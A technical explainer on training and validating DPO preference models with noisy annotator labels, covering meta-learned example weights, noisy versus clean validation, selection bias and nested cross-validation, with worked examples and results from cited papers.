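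Restricting the weight function fixes this problem but gives up the theorem's guarantee. It also makes the noisy data useful, because a rule learned from a few hundred trusted pairs can apply to tens of thousands of others. But MWN-DPO must give the same weight to any two pairs with the same reward difference and sum, even if a careful annotator labeled one and a careless annotator labeled the other. The method therefore depends on unreliable labels differing from reliable ones in these two values. If the model has already learned the annotators' preference for long answers, its reward differences may agree with the labels that most need discounting.

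### Trusted pairs compared with reworded prompts

Qu and colleagues also proposed PACMR-DPO, which needs no checked labels. It keeps the weighting network but replaces the trusted pairs with a consistency test on a subset of the noisy training data, ignoring the subset's labels.

1. A translation system turns each prompt into Chinese and back into English, which rewords it, and leaves the responses alone.
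2. The trial model judges the pair under the original prompt. If it gives either response a probability of at least 0.60, that response becomes the pair's temporary label. Otherwise the pair drops out of the test.
3. The outer loss measures how well the trial model predicts the temporary label under the reworded prompt.

The weights therefore favour training pairs that make the model's judgements stable. Stable judgements can still be wrong, as Qu and colleagues' own checks indicate. They took a model trained without added flips and applied the 0.60 threshold. On Reddit summaries, the judgements on the original and reworded prompts agreed for 94% of the retained pairs, but the temporary labels matched the dataset's for only 83%. On Anthropic-HH the figures were 97% and 76%. Some of the mismatches will be errors in the dataset, but a model with a steady preference for long answers would also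 pass the agreement test.

The comparison with MWN-DPO used the same two tasks. Qu and colleagues flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the training labels at random, then trained Llama-2-7B for one pass over the data. MWN-DPO had 256 trusted pairs for the summaries and 512 for Anthropic-HH. GPT-5.1 judged each method's responses to 800 test prompts against those of plain DPO trained on equally noisy data. It judged each pair of responses in both orders, and inconsistent verdicts counted as ties.

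The table gives win rates in per cent. The "fixed weight" column shows results for a version that uses σ(v) as the weight and does not learn from a meta set. rDPO received the true rate of added flips.

| Task and added flips | rDPO | Fixed weight | MWN-DPO | PACMR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 20% | 45.4 | 55.0 | 52.8 | 61.6 |
| Summaries, 30% | 53.6 | 61.5 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| Summaries, 40% | 52.4 | 49.4 | 62.6 | 61.1 |
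| Anthropic-HH, 20% | 44.5 | 62.6 | 58.9 | 65.1 |
| Anthropic-HH, 30% | 49.9 | 63.9 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| Anthropic-HH, 40% | 41.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 40.6 |

Because ties are common, a method can win fewer than half of its comparisons and still win more than it loses. In the last row, MWN-DPO won 39% of the comparisons, lost about 16% and tied the rest.

PACMR-DPO had the higher win rate in four of the six settings, but most of the gaps are tiny. With 800 prompts, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two win rates is about five points if we treat them as independent. Only the two gaps at 20% flips are larger than that, and both favour PACMR-DPO. Each result comes from a single training run, so the margin doesn't include variation between runs. The choice of PACMR-DPO's threshold may also have helped it. Rewording seems to have done about as well as a few hundred trusted pairs under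 random flips, and perhaps better when the noise was mild.

Comparing MWN-DPO with the fixed weight helps show what the trusted pairs contributed. MWN-DPO clearly beat the fixed weight in only two of the six settings, by 13 points on the summaries at 40% flips and by nearly 10 on Anthropic-HH at 30%. In the other four, the two methods were within four points of each other. As with the random weights on CIFAR-10, part of the benefit of reweighting seems to come from something other than the trusted labels.

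The weights PACMR-DPO learned also separated flipped from unflipped pairs less clearly as noise increased. On the summaries with 20% flips, unflipped pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33, which cuts the flipped pairs' share of the total weight from 20% to about 10%. On Anthropic-HH with 40% flips, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the share fell only from 40% to 39%. The noise already in Anthropic-HH may explain this. If a quarter of its labels were wrong beforehand, flipping 40% at random would leave 45% wrong, close to the 50% expected from random labels.

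Qu and colleagues sampled the trusted pairs from the training data, spreading the sample over text categories. Three language models then judged each pair, and the researchers reversed a label only when all three called it wrong. A wrong label would therefore remain if the models shared a blind spot or if only two of them noticed the error. This check by machines, though cautious, is weaker than a check by qualified people.

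Qu and colleagues call the set "held-out" but don't report removing it from the training split, so it is unclear whether the two overlap. Any overlap would be at most about 0.3% of the training pairs, too little to affect the table much, and the test prompts are separate. Ren and colleagues assumed that the clean examples were part of the training set, so overlap can be deliberate. It would still make the meta-set loss an even worse guide to quality, because the model may have trained on the pairs used to compute it.

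Another possible reason clean labels didn't help more, according to Qu and colleagues, is that a small set can fail to represent the full range of preferences even if its labels are correct. With 256 pairs spread over many kinds of Reddit post, some kinds would have few examples. Qu and colleagues caution against concluding from their results that trusted data is ineffective.

Another way to reduce checking is to compute the outer loss on unchecked labels. *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting Under Label Noise?* (2021) argues that Meta-Weight-Net can work this way because it responds to the average meta-set gradient. The DPO formulas show that this is plausible at the start of training, when every margin is zero and equal random flips shrink the average gradient by a factor of 1 − 2ε without changing its direction. Later in training, the noisy and trusted gradients can point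 in opposite directions. For the pair with η = 0.9 and q = 0.70, noisy labels start to lower the model's probability once it passes 0.70, while trusted labels keep raising it up to 0.90. Where length bias has reversed the crowd's preference, the noisy gradient points the wrong way from the start.

### Overfitting to the meta set

Each round of bilevel reweighting changes the example weights to lower the loss on the meta set, so a fall in that loss mainly shows that the optimisation is working. Teams can easily mistake it for progress. Ren and colleagues proved that this loss never rises during training if the steps are small enough and every update uses the whole clean meta set. The proof involves no new data, so the loss would fall even if the weights were adapting to the peculiarities of a few hundred examples.

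MWN-DPO trains its weighting network on the same trusted pairs many times. The summary task has about 2,900 training steps, with a network update every ten. If each update draws 64 trusted pairs, as in PACMR-DPO, each of the 256 pairs is used about 70 times. The network has nearly 1,300 parameters, assuming the usual bias terms. That is far fewer than learning a separate weight for each training pair would require, but still about five parameters per trusted label.

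In *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced this kind of overfitting. They took 2,000 images of handwritten digits, mislabeled each with probability one half, and learned a separate weight for every image from a meta set of 200. With too few updates, the weights fitted neither the meta set nor the 1,000 test images well. With many updates, the meta-set loss kept falling while the test loss rose, so a developer who watched only the meta-set loss would have kept training past the best point.

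Their theory describes what drives the gap between the two losses. Let m be the size of the meta set, T the number of weight updates, and K the number of training steps before each update. Under smoothness assumptions, with step sizes on the weights that shrink over time, the expected gap is at most of order

T^κ / m, with κ between 0 and 1

ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound also grows with K, exponentially in the worst case. For the simpler procedure of training T models with preset settings and keeping the one with the lowest loss on the same m examples, the bound is of order

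√( log T / m )

Going from 10 to 1,000 tries multiplies the first bound by 10 when κ = 0.5, but the second by only 1.7. A larger meta set helps bilevel methods more, since ten times as many examples divide the first bound by 10 and the second by about 3. These are upper limits, so they indicate how the risk grows but can't be used to calculate the gap for a particular model.

Choosing among preset options did not overfit in any of Bao and colleagues' experiments, but it fit the meta set less well and often did worse on test data, because random search works poorly when there are thousands of weights to set. With fewer settings to choose, the bilevel method had the higher test loss. This is a good reason to prefer a small weighting network to free weights, and to doubt whether a bilevel method is worth using for one or two numbers such as a flip rate. Weight decay, a penalty on large values,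 reduced the bilevel method's overfitting in most cases, whether they applied it to the model or to the weights.

Bao and colleagues' algorithm restarts the model from the same initial parameters after every weight update. Meta-Weight-Net and MWN-DPO continue from the current parameters, so the bound doesn't cover them directly. *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem* (2022) derives bounds for algorithms that update both levels continuously.

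*How Important is the Train-Validation Split in Meta-Learning?* (2020) examines whether to split the data in systems that learn a shared starting point from many small tasks. One design adapts to each task on part of its data and measures the result on the rest, while the other uses all the data for both steps. In a linear model, the split design leads to the best starting point without special assumptions about the data, while the unsplit design generally doesn't. But when the model's assumptions hold, the unsplit design has strictly lower error because it makes fuller use of the data.

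The analogy with noisy preferences is loose, but it supports a split. Some of the training labels here are known to be wrong, and weights chosen to do well on those labels would fit the errors. With or without a split, the loss used to choose the weights is a biased measure of performance, so a separate test set is still needed.

Reweighting also adds settings to choose, such as the weighting network's learning rate, how often to update the network and when to stop. The meta-set loss is a poor guide to these choices because it tends to favour the options that fit the meta set most closely. Bao and colleagues tuned their learning rates and weight decay on another randomly selected set of the same size as the meta set.

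## Choosing settings and stopping time with clean or noisy validation labels

A team that corrects its loss with a flip rate or learns example weights still has to choose a learning rate, a stopping step, and perhaps a filtering threshold. It needs held-out pairs to compare the options, but qualified judges may not have to check those pairs. If label errors are random, the model that ranks more pairs correctly will also tend to agree with more of the crowd's labels, so the team could choose its settings on unchecked pairs and keep its 2,000 trusted ones for other purposes. If the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn, choosing settings on unchecked pairs can favor the worse model.

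### Random flips preserve the ranking

Let A be a model's clean accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which it picks the response that careful judges marked as better. Suppose every crowd label has the same chance ε of being flipped, whatever the pair. The model agrees with the crowd if it is right and the label is correct, which happens on a share A(1 − ε) of pairs, or if it is wrong and the label is flipped, which happens on a share (1 − A)ε. Adding the two gives

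noisy accuracy = ε + (1 − 2ε) · A

At a flip rate of 30%, a model with 80% clean accuracy has a noisy accuracy of 62.0%, and a model with 78% has 61.2%. Both scores are far below the clean accuracies, and even a perfect model would score only 70%, but the better model still scores higher. This holds for any flip rate below 50%, so the team can compare models without knowing the exact rate.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a related theorem for classification with any number of classes. It has three conditions:

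1. The noisy label depends only on the true class, so two examples of the same class are equally likely to get a given wrong label.
2. For every true class, the correct label is more common than any single wrong one.
3. A perfect classifier exists among those under consideration.

Under these conditions, the perfect classifier has the highest accuracy on noisy labels, and any classifier that approaches this maximum also approaches 100% accuracy on clean labels.

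The theorem identifies the best possible classifier, but it doesn't guarantee the order of the imperfect ones a team chooses among. In the earlier example of length bias, for example, 40% of the crowd's labels are wrong when the shorter response is better, and 10% are wrong when the longer one is better. If "shorter is better" and "longer is better" are the two true classes and are equally common, all three conditions can hold.

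| Model | Accuracy when shorter is better | Accuracy when longer is better | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 85% | 66% |
| B | 60% | 95% | 77.5% | 69% |
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

The perfect model has the highest noisy accuracy, as the theorem requires. But if the team has only A and B to choose from, B scores higher on the noisy labels even though its clean accuracy is 7.5 points lower. Chen and colleagues also proved that a model's clean error is at most its shortfall from the maximum noisy accuracy, divided by the smallest gap between the rates of correct and wrong labels in any class. For B that limit is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. B's actual error of 22.5% is within the limit, but the limit doesn't help the team compare B with A.

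### How many noisy pairs replace a clean one

Even when random flips preserve the ranking, they shrink the measured difference between two models, so the team needs more pairs to detect it. If models A and B disagree on 10% of pairs and A's clean accuracy is two points higher, then only A is right on 6% of pairs and only B is right on 4%. If each pair scores +1 when only A is right, −1 when only B is right and 0 otherwise, the average score is 0.02 and the standard deviation is about √0.10, or 0.32. With n pairs, the standard error of the average is 0.32/√n, so the two-point lead equals two standard errors when n is about 1,000. The better model comes out ahead in about 98% of samples of that size.

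With noisy labels, the models disagree on the same 10% of pairs, so the scatter hardly changes, but the average score falls to (1 − 2ε) × 0.02. The number of pairs needed therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)².

| Flip rate | Lead visible on noisy labels | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 points | 1,000 |
| 0.10 | 1.6 points | 1,560 |
| 0.20 | 1.2 points | 2,780 |
| 0.25 | 1.0 point | 4,000 |
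| 0.30 | 0.8 points | 6,250 |
| 0.40 | 0.4 points | 25,000 |

This can be worthwhile. If the crowd's flip rate is 25%, the team could hold out 5,000 of its 50,000 noisy pairs and get as much information about the ranking as from 1,250 clean ones. It would lose a tenth of its training data but use none of its judges' time. At a flip rate of 40%, the same 5,000 pairs would give only as much information as 200 clean ones.

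Labels on pairs where two models agree don't help choose between them. If the team already has two candidates and wants new checked labels to decide between them, the judges need to label only the pairs where the candidates disagree, about 100 out of every 1,000. A 60 to 40 split on those 100 pairs is the same two-standard-error result. The reduction in labeling shrinks as the number of candidates grows, because at least two of them will disagree on more of the pairs. Pairs chosen this way are also a poor sample for estimating the flip rate or any one model's accuracy.

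Chen and colleagues give a separate guarantee for a single score. With 1,000 noisy examples, there is at most a 1% chance that a model's measured noisy accuracy exceeds its true noisy accuracy by more than 4.8 points. They describe this as very tight, but at a 30% flip rate, 4.8 points of noisy accuracy correspond to 12 points of clean accuracy, which is more than most choices of learning rate change it. The guarantee also applies only to a model fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover selection bias.

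### Errors that a model can learn

When flip rates vary, noisy validation effectively gives pairs different weights. Suppose two models disagree on a pair whose flip rate is ε. The crowd's label agrees with the model that is right with probability 1 − ε and with the other with probability ε, so on average the right model gains a lead of 1 − 2ε. A pair with a 10% flip rate therefore counts for 0.8 of a clean pair, and one with a 40% flip rate for only 0.2. At a 70% flip rate, the pair counts for −0.4, so being right lowers a model's expected score.

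A small example shows how such pairs can make noisy validation favor the worse model. Out of 100 held-out pairs, 80 are ordinary, and the crowd mislabels 16 of them at random. In the other 20, the longer response sounds authoritative but is worse, and the crowd prefers it in 14. The overall flip rate is 30%, as before. A perfect model agrees with the crowd on 64 ordinary pairs and 6 misleading ones, so its noisy accuracy is 70%. A model that is perfect on the ordinary pairs but always prefers the longer response on the misleading ones agrees on 64 and 14, so its noisy accuracy is 78%, although its clean accuracy is only 80%. A larger validation set with the same kind of noise would make the team more confident in the wrong choice.

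The best-known measurements of this problem come from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small language model on correct labels, then used its predictions on other examples as the training labels for a larger model. The arrangement was meant to imitate people supervising a system more capable than themselves. The small model's mistakes are far from random, because they come from what it fails to understand. To measure success, the researchers also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling, and computed the performance gap recovered:

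PGR = (accuracy with weak labels − small model's accuracy) / (ceiling − small model's accuracy)

A PGR of 0 means that the large model performs no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it performs as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

On 22 text-classification tasks, Burns and colleagues trained for two passes over the data and kept the version that agreed best with the weak labels on a held-out set. They compared this with keeping the version that was most accurate on the true test labels, which they called "cheating". Stopping on the true labels raised the PGR by 15 percentage points over the final version, and by 10 points over stopping on weak labels. Stopping on weak labels therefore gave roughly a third of the possible gain. If the small model's accuracy were 60% and the ceiling 90%, the 10-point difference in PGR would equal three percentage points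 of accuracy.

Stopping on the true labels was cheating because the researchers used the test set both to choose the version and to score it. They warn that this may slightly overstate the best accuracies, so the 10-point gain is probably a little too high. A team with a separate clean validation set could legitimately choose a version the same way and get most of the gain.

Burns and colleagues also trained reward models on comparisons used for ChatGPT, a task much closer to preference training. They trained for one pass without early stopping. When the large model was much stronger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before the pass ended. Stopping at the best point would have added about 5 points of PGR, in a setting where the model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. The reward model comparison did not include stopping based on weak labels.

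A decline within one pass can't come from memorising individual labels, because the model hasn't yet seen any example twice. It was learning its supervisor's systematic errors, which are just as common in held-out weak labels. A large model that copied its supervisor perfectly would agree with every weak validation label and recover none of the performance gap. The models in the study partly copied their supervisors, since after ordinary training their agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

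Crowd annotators' errors are probably more systematic than random flips but less systematic than a small model's errors. Errors from distraction are unpredictable, but a shared taste for long or confident answers produces a pattern that a model can easily learn.

### Why accuracy is safer than log loss

Developers often watch the loss on held-out data instead of the accuracy, partly because it responds to small changes in the model. With noisy labels this is a mistake even if every flip is random. Let v be the model's margin in favour of the response that is truly better. A flipped label changes the DPO loss from −log σ(v) to −log σ(−v), which adds exactly v. Averaging over random flips gives

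expected noisy loss = clean loss + ε · (average v)

The extra term in the noisy loss grows with the model's confidence in correct answers, and this penalty can outweigh a real advantage. In the following example, the flip rate is 30% and each model gives the same probability to its chosen response every time.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the chosen response | 0.95 | 0.65 |
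| Clean accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Noisy accuracy | 66% | 62% |
| Clean log loss | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Noisy log loss | 1.05 | 0.67 |

Model A is better than Model B on both clean measures and on noisy accuracy. Its noisy log loss, however, is worse than B's and also worse than the 0.69 a model would get by giving every response a probability of one half. Accuracy avoids the problem because reversing a label only switches the score between 0 and 1, however confident the model was.

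A team that wants to use a loss for validation could compute the rDPO loss on its noisy validation pairs, but it would need trusted pairs to estimate the flip rate, and the scores would be more variable. Accuracy, even with clean labels, only measures how well a model ranks existing responses, and the earlier experiments with plain DPO and label smoothing showed that the models that rank best don't necessarily write the best responses.

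A large benchmark of methods for finding mislabelled examples combines log loss with patterned errors. In *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) used 19 text and tabular datasets with both true labels and labels from automatic rules. A rule might mark every message containing a link as spam. The aggregated rule labels were wrong for 3% to 50% of examples, depending on the dataset.

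In the main pipeline, a detector scores how trustworthy each training label looks, the pipeline deletes the least trusted examples, and a classifier trains on the rest. George and colleagues drew 12 settings for the detector and 12 for the classifier, then tried ten deletion thresholds, from 0 to 90%, for every combination, which gave 1,440 candidates for each pipeline. They chose among the candidates by their loss on held-out data, once with noisy labels and once with clean ones.

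Filtering improved on ordinary training in most cases when the validation labels were clean, but gave no improvement when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the threshold chosen most often was zero, which means no filtering. George and colleagues attribute this to the noisy validation set having the same errors as the training set, so those errors count as correct during validation.

Both problems described above could produce this result. A classifier trained on the full data learns the rules' mistakes, and repeating them raises its validation score. It also learns to be less confident, which improves its log loss on noisy labels. The benchmark doesn't show how much each problem contributed, so it doesn't prove that noisy validation can never find a useful threshold. A team that compared thresholds by accuracy, on labels with mostly random errors, might do better.

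George and colleagues also conclude from the need for clean labels that it is wasteful to use trusted examples only to choose a threshold when a model could learn from them directly.

### Where noisy labels did as well as clean ones

The strongest results for noisy validation come from image classification. Chen and colleagues corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10, held out 5,000 of the 50,000 noisy training images and kept the version of the model with the highest accuracy on them. When they moved 40% of the labels to other classes at random, ordinary training ended at 74.2% test accuracy, while the version chosen on noisy labels reached 90.1%. When they instead moved 40% of the labels in certain classes to a similar class, such as from deer to horse, the accuracies were 79.5% and 89.1%. Each figure is an average of three runs. In these experiments, early stopping on noisy labels was much better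 than no early stopping, but there was no clean validation set for comparison.

Chen and colleagues compared clean and noisy validation labels on Clothing1M, a collection of shopping images with real label errors. They chose the stopping point first with the dataset's 14,000 clean validation images, then with 14,000 noisy images drawn from the training set. With ordinary training, test accuracy was 68.99% using the clean images and 69.12% using the noisy ones. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of each figure is nearly half a percentage point, so the two results are indistinguishable.

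This was an easy test, however. The training run had only ten passes and both runs used the same hyperparameters, so there was little to choose between with the validation set. Keeping the last version gave about 68%, so choosing a version by validation gained only around one point. Clothing1M probably does contain errors that a model can learn, but the result suggests that they do little harm when the candidates are nearly equal.

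*Set a Thief to Catch a Thief* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes more ambitious use of noisy labels. Its method corrects the training labels themselves by repeating four steps many times.

1. Split the noisy examples at random into two halves.
2. Fit a simple linear model to the labels of the first half, using image features from a neural network.
3. Predict the labels of the second half, and adjust the first half's labels in the direction that would have reduced the prediction error.
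4. Put the adjusted labels back, draw two new halves and start again.

The second half is a meta set with unchecked labels, although the paper calls it a validation set. On CIFAR-10 with artificial errors, Wang and colleagues replaced it with clean sets of different sizes and measured how many training labels ended up correct. The noisy half consistently worked better than 1,000 clean examples, the usual number for such methods, and about as well as 1,500 to 3,000.

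Half of CIFAR-10 is 25,000 images, so with the default settings each clean example was worth between 8 and 17 noisy ones. That makes noisy labels attractive when they are free, but the test conditions favoured them. The artificial errors depended only on the true class, so nothing else in an image could reveal whether its label was wrong. Having ten classes also helps, because if half of the labels move evenly to the other nine classes, the correct label is still nine times as common as any wrong one. A preference pair has only two possible labels, so flipping half of the labels in a dataset leaves no information. Results for images at 50% or 80% noise therefore don't carry over to preference data at the same rates.

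Wang and colleagues also tested a compromise, in which a program selects the noisy examples that look correct and treats them as clean. They tried selecting examples by low training loss, by agreement with their nearest neighbours, and by confident membership of a cluster, with the cluster providing the label. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 training labels that were correct after the correction step.

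| Errors | Low loss | Neighbours | Clusters | Random noisy examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, spread over all classes | 92.0 | 93.3 | 89.8 | 94.3 |
| 80%, spread over all classes | 74.4 | Failed | 84.3 | 92.6 |
| 20%, to similar classes | 91.9 | 93.7 | 93.7 | 95.5 |
| 40%, to similar classes | Failed | 82.7 | 90.1 | 93.0 |

Random noisy examples did best in every row. Automatic picking removes unusual examples along with wrong labels, and Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to this distortion. Their plots of the image features show that the picked examples cover only part of the clean data. A team that kept only the preference pairs its current model is confident about would run the same risk, and would also choose settings using pairs on which the candidates rarely disagree.

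Whether noisy validation labels are good enough seems to depend as much on the decision being made as on the kind of noise. A filtering threshold determines how much of the annotators' error stays in the training data, so validation labels with the same errors are bound to be a poor guide for choosing it. The assumed flip rate in rDPO has the same problem, and so does the stopping step if the model learns the errors later than it learns the task. Learning rate and batch size are less directly connected to the noise, so accuracy on noisy labels is more likely to be good enough for choosing them.

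The team in the running example can check this for its own data because it kept the crowd's label next to each checked one. It can take the trusted pairs on which two candidate models disagree and count how often the crowd was wrong. If the crowd was wrong on 25 of 100 such pairs, the flip rate is about the same as in the whole dataset, and a large noisy validation set should rank the two models correctly. If it was wrong on 55, noisy validation would probably pick the worse model. The trusted pairs used for this check belong to the clean validation set.

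### Stopping without validation labels

Developers can also decide when to stop without any held-out labels, most simply by fixing the length of training in advance. Burns and colleagues fixed it at five passes over the data for chess puzzles and one pass for the reward models. This avoids using noisy labels to choose when to stop, but the reward-model results show that even one pass can be too long.

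The training length and other settings can be tuned on a different task that has correct labels. In their text-classification experiments, Burns and colleagues tuned their methods only on smaller models and 8 of the 22 datasets, then used the same settings on the full GPT-4 model and the remaining datasets. This works better the more similar the tasks are. For example, a stopping step tuned on a dataset with 10% noise could be far too late for one with 35%.

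Other stopping rules use a signal from training. Wang and colleagues' label correction stops when the corrected labels hardly change from one random split to the next, or after a maximum number of splits. They set the maximum so that almost every example's label should have been open to correction at least once, which takes about 29 rounds for 50,000 examples split in half. With 80% of CIFAR-10's labels corrupted, the full method ended with 96.9% of the training labels correct and a test accuracy of 95.2%. These results don't isolate the effect of the stopping rule, because the noisy half guided every correction made before stopping. Stable labels can also be wrong, since if the crowd shares a preference for long answers, the procedure could settle on labels that preserve it.

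A developer could apply a similar idea to the model's predictions by counting how many training pairs change their predicted winner between one saved version and the next. This number should fall while the model learns the broad pattern. If the model then starts to memorise individual wrong labels, predictions that had settled on the better response will switch to the one wrongly labelled as the winner, and the number should rise again. The developer would stop training at the low point in between. This method assumes that memorisation is a separate, later phase, which fits random flips and many passes over the data much better than a single pass in which the model gradually absorbs its annotators' bias.

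Another approach makes the stopping time less important. Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that strengthens the large model's confident predictions, even where they contradict the weak labels. The target for each example becomes a mixture, with weight 1 − α on the weak label and α on the model's own choice, and α rises to 0.75 for the largest models. When the gap between the small and large models was wide, stopping on true labels had given a PGR 15 points higher than stopping on weak ones. The extra term reduced that difference to about 5 points.

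Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show a similar effect for Co-teaching, in which two networks choose low-loss training examples for each other. With 40% of the labels changed at random, the final version reached 92.2% accuracy, and the version chosen using noisy validation labels reached only 92.4%. Noise-robust training doesn't always remove the need to stop early. Under the same noise, a method with a loss based on mutual information averaged 41.6% accuracy at the end of training, with very large differences between runs, while the versions chosen using noisy labels averaged 91.1%. Co-teaching also added a setting to choose, the length of an initial period of ordinary training, which Chen and colleagues found it needed under heavy noise. They tried 30, 60 and 120 passes and used 60.

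## What goes wrong when one split does two jobs

Trusted pairs are expensive, so a team will be tempted to use the same ones to learn example weights, choose settings and report a score. Learning weights and choosing settings on the same pairs produces a worse model. Testing on pairs already used for either job can leave the model unharmed but make its score too high.

### Three overlaps

Suppose a team uses the same 500 trusted pairs as both its meta set and its clean validation set. It learns weights on these pairs with two weighting networks, one small and one large, and keeps the network whose model ranks more of the pairs correctly. The small network's model has a true accuracy of 72% but scores 73%, because its weights have adapted slightly to the pairs. The large network's weights have adapted more, so its model scores 76% with a true accuracy of only 70%. The team picks the large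 network and loses two points of true accuracy. Reusing the set in this way favours flexible weights, weak penalties and late stopping, since all of these help the weights fit the meta set. A separate test set would still correctly measure the chosen model's accuracy as 70%, but the team wouldn't know that it had rejected a better model.

*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) shows how strong this effect can be in small classifiers. Cawley and Talbot trained two versions of a Gaussian process classifier on 13 benchmark datasets, a simple one with a single scale setting for all input features and a flexible one with a separate setting for each. They tuned both by how probable the model made the training labels. By that measure, the flexible version was better on all 13 datasets, but it had higher test error on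 nine. On one dataset, its error was 8.6%, compared with 4.4% for the simple version.

If a team also uses its validation set as the test set, its choice of settings is no worse, but the reported score is too high. The team chose those settings partly because they happened to score well on the same pairs.

An overlap between the meta set and the test set also raises the score, this time because the model has adapted to the shared pairs. If 200 of 500 test pairs came from the meta set, and the model scores 90% on those but 70% on new pairs, the test score is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 70 = 78%. A larger test set doesn't reduce this inflation if the overlapping share stays the same. The overlap also makes comparisons with plain DPO unfair, since plain DPO doesn't learn from the trusted pairs and so gets no boost from them.

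| Pairs shared by | What the overlap distorts | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Meta and validation sets | Choice of settings and stopping point | Towards options that overfit the meta set |
| Validation and test sets | Reported accuracy | Too high, especially after many tries |
| Meta and test sets | Reported accuracy and comparisons between methods | Too high for methods that learn from trusted pairs |

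### The arithmetic of selection bias

Suppose the team tries 50 settings, and every one produces a model with a true accuracy of exactly 70%. It scores each model on 500 validation pairs. The standard error of a single score is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) = 0.0205

or about two points. Each score is right on average, but the best of the 50 is not, because the team selected it for being high.

If the 50 errors are independent and roughly normal, we can calculate the size of the bias. The probability that one score lies less than z standard errors above the truth is Φ(z), so the probability that all 50 do is Φ(z)⁵⁰, which equals one half when z is about 2.2. The best score therefore overstates the truth by more than 4.5 points half the time. The average overstatement is slightly larger, at 2.25 standard errors or 4.6 points, so the team would typically report 74.6% for a model whose true accuracy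 is 70%.

The same calculation gives the average bias, in percentage points, for other numbers of settings and pairs.

| Settings tried | 500 pairs | 2,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.6 | 3.3 |

Using four times as many pairs halves the bias. Trying 1,000 settings instead of 10 only doubles it, so the first few tries cause much of the bias.

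The real bias is usually smaller, because the team scores every model on the same 500 pairs. If those pairs happen to be easy, all 50 scores rise together. This shared luck makes the winner's score uncertain, but it doesn't help any setting win or raise the winner's score on average. Only the pairs on which the models disagree can separate them. If any two models disagree on a share d of the n pairs, the luck specific to each model has a standard deviation of about √(d/2n). With d = 10% and n = 500, that is one point instead of two, and the bias falls from 4.6 points to about 2.2.

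In practice, settings also differ in quality, so choosing among them is worthwhile even though the winning score is biased. If the true accuracies of the 50 models have a standard deviation of one point, the same as the luck specific to each model, the winner will score about 3.2 points above the average model. Half of that lead, 1.6 points, is a real improvement that will carry over to new pairs, and the other half is luck.

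### An evaluation shortcut that changed the winner

Cawley and Talbot also measured what happens when researchers separate tuning from testing carelessly. Each of their 13 datasets came with many random divisions into training and test examples (100 for most datasets). They compared a careful procedure, which tunes the classifier afresh on the training part of each division, with a popular shortcut, which tunes on only the first five divisions, takes the median of each setting and uses those medians for every division. With the shortcut, some examples used to choose the settings are also test examples in other divisions.

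For one classifier, kernel ridge regression, the shortcut lowered the measured error on 11 of the 13 datasets. The largest drop was on a heart-disease dataset, from 16.7% to 15.7%. On several datasets, the bias was larger than the typical difference between classifiers. Under the careful procedure, kernel ridge regression and two other classifiers were statistically indistinguishable, but when Cawley and Talbot applied the shortcut to kernel ridge regression alone, it appeared significantly better than the other two.

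The comparison was still unfair when every classifier used the shortcut. On five datasets, the bias differed significantly between kernel ridge regression and the Gaussian process classifier, favouring kernel ridge regression each time. Methods whose tuning is less reliable can benefit more from a procedure that hides tuning errors.

Reused test examples only partly explained the shortcut's lower errors. Cawley and Talbot repeated the comparison on artificial data with no overlap between any of the sets, and the shortcut still gave lower errors. It used the median of five tuning runs, which is steadier than a single run, so it tested a better-tuned classifier than a user with one training set would get. A fair evaluation therefore has to include the tuning exactly as a user would do it.

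### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation separates tuning from testing without reserving a permanent test set. It uses an inner loop to choose settings and an outer loop to measure performance.

1. Divide the data into, say, five outer folds, and put one aside.
2. Divide the other four-fifths into inner folds. For each setting, train on all but one of the inner folds and score the model on the one left out, until every inner fold has had its turn. Keep the setting with the best average.
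3. Retrain with that setting on the whole four-fifths, and score the model once on the outer fold put aside in step 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other outer folds, and average the five scores.
5. To get the model for actual use, run the selection procedure once more on all the data.

The average estimates how well the whole procedure works, including its mistakes in choosing settings. The five rounds may well choose different settings, so the average doesn't measure the performance of any one choice. It also slightly underestimates performance, because each round has less data than the final training run.

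Nested cross-validation with 50 settings, five outer folds and four inner folds takes more than 1,000 training runs, which few teams could afford for a language model. A team that trains only on noisy pairs and uses its trusted pairs only for validation can skip nearly all of these runs. It trains its 50 models once, chooses the best on 400 of the 500 trusted pairs, and scores that model on the other 100. It repeats the choosing and scoring until each group of 100 has been the test set. If every model's true accuracy is 70%, the expected average of the five scores is 70%, instead of the 74.6% expected when the same 500 pairs both choose and score the model. The saving disappears if the trusted pairs also help set the example weights, because the team must then learn new weights and retrain for every round.

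Every step that uses the trusted labels has to be inside the resampling loop. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, a textbook section on choosing input features, explains that the scores can't measure the effect of a choice made outside the resampling. A team makes this mistake if it uses all its trusted pairs to decide which noisy pairs to delete before dividing the trusted pairs into folds. The bias also returns if the team runs nested cross-validation for ten methods and reports only the best average.

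### Using the same holdout again and again

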